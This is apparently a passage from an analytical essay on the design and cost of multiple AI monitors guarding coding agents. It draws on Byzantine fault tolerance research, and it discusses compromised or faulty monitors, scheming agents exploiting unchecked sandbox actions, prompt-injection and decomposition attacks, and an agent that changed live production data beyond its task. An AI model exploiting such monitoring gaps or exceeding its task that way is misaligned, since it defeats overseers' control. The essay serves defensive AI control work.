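Many of an agent's other actions are easy to reverse, such as editing a file whose earlier versions the company keeps. For these, one monitor could decide immediately, and two others could recheck a random 10% of its verdicts overnight. This costs 2.4 cents per action instead of 6. If the first monitor gives wrong verdicts on 1% of actions and the rechecks are reliable, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong verdict within about 3,000 actions. By then the monitor will have made about 30 mistakes, which people would need to find and reverse.

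### What a signed record can prove

If an accusation alone is enough to remove a monitor, compromised monitors could get honest ones removed. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that relies on proof instead. Every machine logs the messages it sends and receives, and regularly signs a hash of the whole log so that it can't rewrite entries later. Other machines, called its *witnesses*, replay the log on a reference copy of the software. If the output differs, the signed log proves that the machine broke the rules, and anyone can check the proof.

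PeerReview never declares a correct machine faulty, but it cannot prove every fault. A silent machine may just be slow, so the others can only treat it as suspect until it answers. A log also cannot prove that a report about the outside world is false. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its messages follow the protocol, so detecting the error takes other evidence, such as readings from nearby stations.

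A wrong verdict, much like the false weather report, doesn't prove that a monitor is compromised. If a monitor approves deleting backups that the company needs, its signature proves only that it gave this verdict, and an honest monitor might have made the same mistake. If a monitor signs both an approval and a rejection of the same action, the two signatures do prove that it broke the rules. This test is fair to honest monitors only if the software around each model never signs a second verdict on the same action.

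Replay can also add a lot of overhead. In a test with two witnesses for each file server, throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. The servers came close to their normal speed during short bursts if they postponed the replays. For monitors, a gateway can check for contradictory signatures without running any model, so this part of accountability adds almost no overhead.

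If machines have to agree and too many are compromised, signatures can still identify culprits afterwards. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) study groups of 3t + 1 machines built to tolerate t faults. When two conflicting decisions each have 2t + 1 votes from the same round, at least t + 1 machines must have signed both, by the same overlap count as before. Culprits can also cheat in less obvious ways while the leader changes, but if machines running PBFT sign every message, one honest machine's record is enough to prove the guilt of t + 1 machines, provided no more than 2t are compromised.

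Some measures that reduce the overhead of agreement destroy this evidence. PBFT's faster authentication codes rely on a key that sender and receiver share, so the receiver could have made the code itself. Sheng and colleagues show that a version of PBFT using these codes can't prove any machine guilty. HotStuff's threshold signatures hide which machines voted, so Sheng and colleagues replace them with signatures that list the voters, which may require more communication. With only 2t + 1 machines, no agreement protocol can guarantee proof against more than one culprit, even with the records of every honest machine.

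*CFT-Forensics* (2023) adds accountability to protocols designed to tolerate only crashes, such as Raft and Paxos. A single compromised machine can still cause conflicting decisions, but an audit can then prove at least one machine guilty. For AI monitors, full signatures are worth using because they require far less computation than reading the record.

### Replacing monitors on a schedule

A compromised machine may behave correctly until it attacks, so the system in Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* restarts every machine at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects it. Each restart loads clean software from storage that an attacker can't change, replaces the machine's keys and checks its data against the other machines' copies. The limit of f compromised machines then applies within one period, and any number may be compromised over the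 system's lifetime.

In the tests, recovery took 43 to 144 seconds, including a simulated 30-second restart. This allowed periods of roughly 4 to 10 minutes, with little effect on response times.

Short periods between restarts help because an attacker has less time to take over a second server before the first one recovers. Suppose attackers take over an average of one monitor's server a month, at random times, and the company can tolerate one compromised monitor. The chance that two are compromised at once during a year is about 18% with daily restarts and less than 1% with hourly restarts.

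A restarting machine can't vote, so the group needs extra members. In *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues give the total group size as 3f + 2k + 1 when machines must agree and up to k restart at once. For a firewall that doesn't need this kind of agreement, they give 2f + k + 1. Both match the earlier formulas for honest mistakes, with e = 0 and u = k, because a restarting monitor is one that fails to answer.

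| f | k | One gateway: monitors | Several gateways: monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

When f = 1 and k = 1, a single gateway can call any three monitors that are running, so the fourth needn't add to the reading cost. With several gateways, each action needs four approvals instead of three.

Sousa and colleagues combine scheduled restarts with restarts triggered by accusations. It takes f + 1 accusers to restart a machine, so at least one of them must be honest. If f + 1 machines are certain that it is faulty, it restarts immediately. If some of the accusers only suspect it, it waits for a reserved slot, so that mistaken suspicions can't take too many good machines out of service at once.

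This safeguard is weaker for AI monitors, because honest ones can make the same mistake. If three monitors accept a forged invoice and a fourth correctly rejects it, the three may flag the fourth as compromised. When monitors disagree, someone should therefore check the evidence before removing one.

### When the fault is in the model

Restarting a monitor from a clean copy helps if an attacker has taken over its server, stolen its signing key or planted false notes in its stored memory. It does little against a misleading record, because a model that keeps no memory between checks already starts fresh each time and can be fooled again on the next action. It does nothing if the fault is in the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, because the clean copy contains the same weights.

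Castro and Liskov note that their method isn't useful if failures are strongly correlated. They suggest running different software on different machines, or producing a new version at each restart so that an attacker has limited time to find a weakness in each version. Rotating between models would similarly make it harder for an agent to prepare for a particular monitor. But a model with a hidden fault would still be used some of the time, and a single turn might be enough to let a harmful action through.

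To replace such a monitor, the overseer has to replace its model and remove every other monitor that runs the same model. Further training might correct the fault, but it might instead teach the model to pass the tests that exposed the fault. The replacement needs to be capable enough to judge the agent's work and unlikely to share the fault, which may rule out later versions from the same developer. Few such models exist, so an overseer can't replace them as freely as it could replace servers. A company that starts with five separate model families and discards three has only two left, too few for a rule that is both safe and live if either may be compromised.

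## What does the total overhead come to for a working AI agent?

For a coding agent that does most of its work in a restricted environment, tolerating two compromised monitors adds about 10% to 16% to the cost of running the agent. If the monitors check every action instead, the same protection more than doubles that cost. If the company runs too few monitors, human review can cost over ten times as much as the agent. These estimates depend mainly on what one monitor costs and how often it has to run.

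### What companies report for a single monitor

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its chatbot from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on estimated token prices for a random sample of real queries. The classifiers also made the model refuse another 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

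Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that uses 3.5% as much computation as the old one and refuses 0.05% of queries. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and only the 5.5% it flags as suspicious goes to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. That is consistent with the paper's figure, since 3.5% of the old system's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

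These figures cover only computation. They leave out delay, the time people lose to wrong refusals, and the 1,700 hours testers spent attacking the new system. They also come from conversations about a few dangerous subjects, and those conversations may be easier to judge than an agent's actions.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* puts the overhead of monitoring coding agents at 3–5% of the agent's cost, or 1–3% in a cheaper mode. Apollo, a British AI safety company, reports that its monitor catches 93% of severe failures and blocks less than 1% of harmless actions, but it sells the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible small effect on tokens, cost and delay. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for its own monitor's tokens in August 2026, so it presumably finds the cost bearable.

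### Multiplying by the number of monitors

Let r be the cost of one monitor as a share of the cost of running the agent. The computing overhead is then r times the number of monitors the gateway calls.

| Design | Calls | r = 1% | r = 4% | r = 23.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway, f = 1 | 3 | 3% | 12% | 71% |
| One gateway, f = 2 | 5 | 5% | 20% | 119% |
| Staged calling, f = 1 | 2.05 | 2% | 8% | 49% |
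| Staged calling, f = 2 | 3.1 | 3% | 12% | 73% |
| Full agreement, f = 1 | 4 | 4% | 16% | 95% |
| Full agreement, f = 2 | 7 | 7% | 28% | 166% |

The rows for staged calling assume that the first monitors disagree on 5% of actions. The messages for full agreement add too little overhead to affect the percentages.

If each monitor adds 1% to the cost of running the agent, redundancy adds little, since even seven monitors raise the total by only 7%. The total doubles when the overhead per monitor, r, reaches 33% with three monitors, 20% with five, or 14% with seven.

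However, the 1% figure is a poor basis for estimating the overhead of several monitors. Anthropic's probe adds little computation because it reuses the protected model's internal activity. Another company's monitor has no access to that activity, and a second probe on the same model would share many of the first one's weaknesses. Before Cunningham and colleagues added the probe, their two-stage system used 27.8% as much computation as the original system, or about 6.6% of the model's computation. Five separate monitors that each used this much would add 33%.

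### Why one monitor costs 1% and another 20%

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that a coding agent's bill consists mostly of the text it reads, even with discounts for text the model has recently processed. A monitor also reads far more than it writes. Its relative cost is therefore roughly

> r = (monitor's price per token ÷ agent's price) × (share of the record it reads) × (share of actions it checks).

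Suppose the clean-up job takes 20 commands, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The agent rereads the growing record before every command, so it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens. At five dollars per million tokens, that costs $1.05. A monitor that reads the same text at one dollar per million costs 21 cents, so r is 20% and five monitors double the bill. (This ignores discounts and the cost of writing.)

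A monitor that rereads everything has to read 820,000 tokens in a job with 40 commands, almost four times as many as in a job with 20. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares several monitors, some of which reread everything in this way. The simplest reads only the agent's current message, so the number of tokens it reads grows only in proportion to the length of the job, but it may miss a *decomposition attack*, in which a user splits a harmful request into parts that each look innocent.

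Checking fewer actions saves more. Anthropic lets its coding agent read files and edit the current project without a check, because users can review and reverse those edits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's agent, Codex, which works in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. A second model reviews any action that needs to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 needed review.

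If monitors check only that 7.2% of actions, r falls from 20% to 1.4%, and five monitors add 7% to the bill instead of 100%. OpenAI's documentation for this feature, *Auto-review*, advises companies to adjust the sandbox first if too many routine actions need review. But the monitors never see what the agent does inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a scheming model could exploit this.

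Using different models also makes each reading more expensive. When Anthropic's monitor checks an action a second time, more carefully, almost the whole prompt is discounted because the same model has just read it. With five different models, each model's first reading would be charged at full price.

### How long the agent waits

A gateway that acts on the q-th approval doesn't have to wait for the slowest monitors. Suppose each monitor takes longer than 30 seconds on 5% of actions, independently of the others. If the gateway waits for all five monitors, 23% of actions take longer than 30 seconds. If it needs only three approvals, that falls to 0.12%. But if two compromised monitors stay silent, the gateway has to wait for all three honest ones, and the figure rises to 14%.

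Strong monitors can be slow. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models. The fastest good monitors were Claude Opus 4.7, which took a median of about 20 seconds to judge a session, and Gemini 3 Flash, which took about 36. Each model had to write a detailed justification, and Apollo isn't fully confident in these timings. At 20 seconds per check, reviewing all 20 commands would add almost seven minutes to the hour-long clean-up job, while reviewing 7.2% of them would add about half a minute on average.

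Checking after execution removes the wait, but by then the harm may already have happened. Pramod and colleagues measured how many messages pass between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that carries out the attacker's goal. The median was ten messages for decomposition attacks but two for *prompt injections*, in which a web page or e-mail contains instructions that the agent follows. A monitor that looks at every tenth message would be too late for most prompt injections.

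UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, simulated the deployment of a deceptive coding agent and found that checking its actions afterwards added much less overhead but was less safe. A weaker monitor that reviewed each action before it ran did better than the best monitor that checked afterwards. An overseer can combine the two approaches, as Apollo Research's *Watcher* does. It uses blocking monitors for actions that could do irreversible harm, and other monitors that periodically review the whole session for problems no single action would reveal.

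### Blocked actions and human hours

Suppose a gateway requires approval from three of five monitors, and two of the monitors are compromised and reject everything. All three honest monitors must then approve each action. If each honest monitor independently rejects 5% of good actions, the gateway blocks 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of them. If a person takes five minutes to review each blocked action, 10,000 good actions lead to 119 hours of review.

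The last column of the table shows what happens if the compromised monitors approve bad actions instead and each honest monitor independently misses 17% of them, the rate for Anthropic's monitor.

| Monitors | Approvals required | Good actions blocked | Review time per 10,000 actions | Bad actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 14.3% | 119 hours | 43% |
| 6 | 3 | 1.4% | 12 hours | 53% |
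| 7 | 3 | 0.12% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 7 | 4 | 2.3% | 19 hours | 20% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.22% | 2 hours | 27% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.38% | 3 hours | 10% |

Adding two monitors to the original five saves 118 hours. But if the number of required approvals stays at three, each new monitor is one more that might wrongly approve a bad action. Requiring four approvals from seven monitors allows for one such mistake, and requiring five from nine allows for two. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) found the same trade-off in a simulation with five validators, where the rules that blocked the least good work were also the most vulnerable to validators that approved everything.

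At $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5, as in the earlier examples. With three required approvals, the sixth monitor lowers the share of blocked actions by 12.9 percentage points, so it is worth up to 64 cents per reading. The seventh is worth up to 6.4 cents and the eighth half a cent. In Apollo's comparison, the recommended single models cost between 4 cents (Gemini 3 Flash) and 42 cents (Claude Opus 4.8) per session. The sixth monitor would be worth buying at either price, but the seventh only at the lower one.

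These savings arise only while the two compromised monitors are rejecting everything. If all five monitors are honest, they block just 0.12% of good actions. At 2 cents per reading, the sixth and seventh monitors recover their cost only if such an attack is under way at least 5% of the time. Staged calling reduces that cost.

A false rejection rate of 5% is also high for a deployed system. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses that rate to set its monitor's threshold, but in a research test of whole runs, not a product that checks single actions. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reports, five monitors with two saboteurs would block 1.2% of good actions, and reviewing those would take ten hours instead of 119. A sixth monitor would still be worth up to 6 cents per reading, but a seventh would save almost nothing.

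The review burden at OpenAI is much smaller. In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, the automatic reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions it checked. Codex found a safer alternative for four of them and asked the user about the other three. At five minutes each, those three questions take 15 minutes per 10,000 actions. Without the automatic reviewer, a person would have been asked about all 720 actions, which would take 60 hours at the same pace.

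Some actions deserve a review even if they are probably fine. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a code reviewer should report a problem only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking the report plus the expected harm from a false alarm. By the same reasoning, if wrongly deleting the backups would cost the company $10,000, a five-dollar review is worthwhile whenever the chance that the deletion is wrong exceeds one in 2,000.

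### Adding it up

In the clean-up job, the agent costs $1.05 per 20 commands, or $525 for 10,000 actions. Each monitor costs about 1 cent per check on average, because the record is shorter early in the job. Honest monitors again reject 5% of good actions, and a person reviews every blocked action for $5. The table shows the total overhead, computing plus human review, as a share of the agent's own cost.

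| Actions checked | Monitors | Approvals required | No monitor compromised | Two monitors reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5 | 3 | 111% | 1,458% |
| All 10,000 | 7 | 3 | 140% | 151% |
| All 10,000 | 9 | 5 | 180% | 216% |
| 720 | 5 | 3 | 8% | 105% |
| 720 | 7 | 3 | 10% | 11% |
| 720 | 9 | 5 | 13% | 16% |

Reducing the number of checks affects the total cost more than choosing between seven monitors and nine. Five monitors are cheapest only if the two compromised ones don't block good actions. When they do, human review makes up most of the cost. Nine monitors are probably the best value for the 720 riskier actions, since they cost only slightly more than seven and still work if two honest monitors make mistakes.

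The review costs in this table are probably overestimates, because agents often find another way to do the job after a refusal. But adding monitors will prevent fewer reviews if the monitors tend to reject the same good actions.

### Would one better monitor be a better use of the money?

The company could instead spend the money on improving a single monitor, and good evidence shows that this works. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate classifiers for questions and answers with one that read both together, and testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. The change increased computation by 50%, whereas adding two more classifiers would have tripled it. Trębacz and colleagues found in 2025 that a code reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run the code.

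Testing a monitor against attacks can also help. Anthropic had Apollo attack its coding monitor, then improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Its miss rate on these artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *No One Monitor Fits All* compares five models and five ways of using them. GPT-5 needed only to read the agent's record directly, while a debate between models helped the older GPT-4o considerably. The weakest monitors gained little from any of the more elaborate methods.

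The evidence for using several monitors is about equally strong. Apollo found that averaging the scores of two cheap models often beat using a single expensive one, and that calling a second model was almost always better than calling the same one twice. But the best group of three models did only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8 alone, with a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference scores compared to 0.90, at about twice the price. The reference scores came from language models, so the comparison partly measures how well models agree with one another.

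*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* tested twelve monitors made from one small model with different prompts and training. The best group of three improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical monitors did. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found that combining their probe with a small classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers, whose judgements were more alike.

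The miss rates from Anthropic's test allow a rough comparison between one improved monitor, which misses 7% of bad actions, and three ordinary monitors, which each miss 12% and decide by majority vote. If the three make independent mistakes, they miss only 4% and are the better choice. If they always make the same mistakes, they still miss 12%, and the improved monitor is better unless each monitor has more than about a 6.5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others.

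None of these experiments included a compromised monitor, and improving a monitor doesn't protect an overseer if that monitor is the only one and it is compromised. But an improvement such as better access to evidence can benefit every monitor in a group. So it seems sensible to make one monitor good first, then add others for actions where a single wrongful approval would be disastrous.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

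Using a variety of monitors adds overhead beyond the price of the extra readings. Apollo found that models from the same company tend to misjudge the same sessions, with error correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 among GPT models. An overseer therefore needs monitors from several suppliers. Each supplier adds a contract, a security review, and another outside company with access to the agent's records.

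Giving the monitors separate evidence takes engineering work. If connecting them to a second reliable record of which backups the company needs costs $20,000 a year, and the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, this adds 5.5 cents per action, which is more than the cost of two readings of the full record.

The overseer also has to recalibrate the monitors whenever a monitor's model changes, because different models judge the same behaviour very differently. In one of Apollo's examples, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference severity score was 8 out of 10. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, although Sonnet had correctly identified the violation. If a company blocked every action scored 7 or higher and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus without adjusting the threshold, this action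 would go through.

Running 2,000 test cases through five monitors each month costs $200 at 2 cents per reading. If people also have to prepare or check 200 new cases at $5 each, the total is $1,200 a month, or 4 cents per action. Adding the second record brings these fixed costs to 9.5 cents per action, almost as much as having five monitors read the full record. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would pay about a tenth of a cent per action for the same work.
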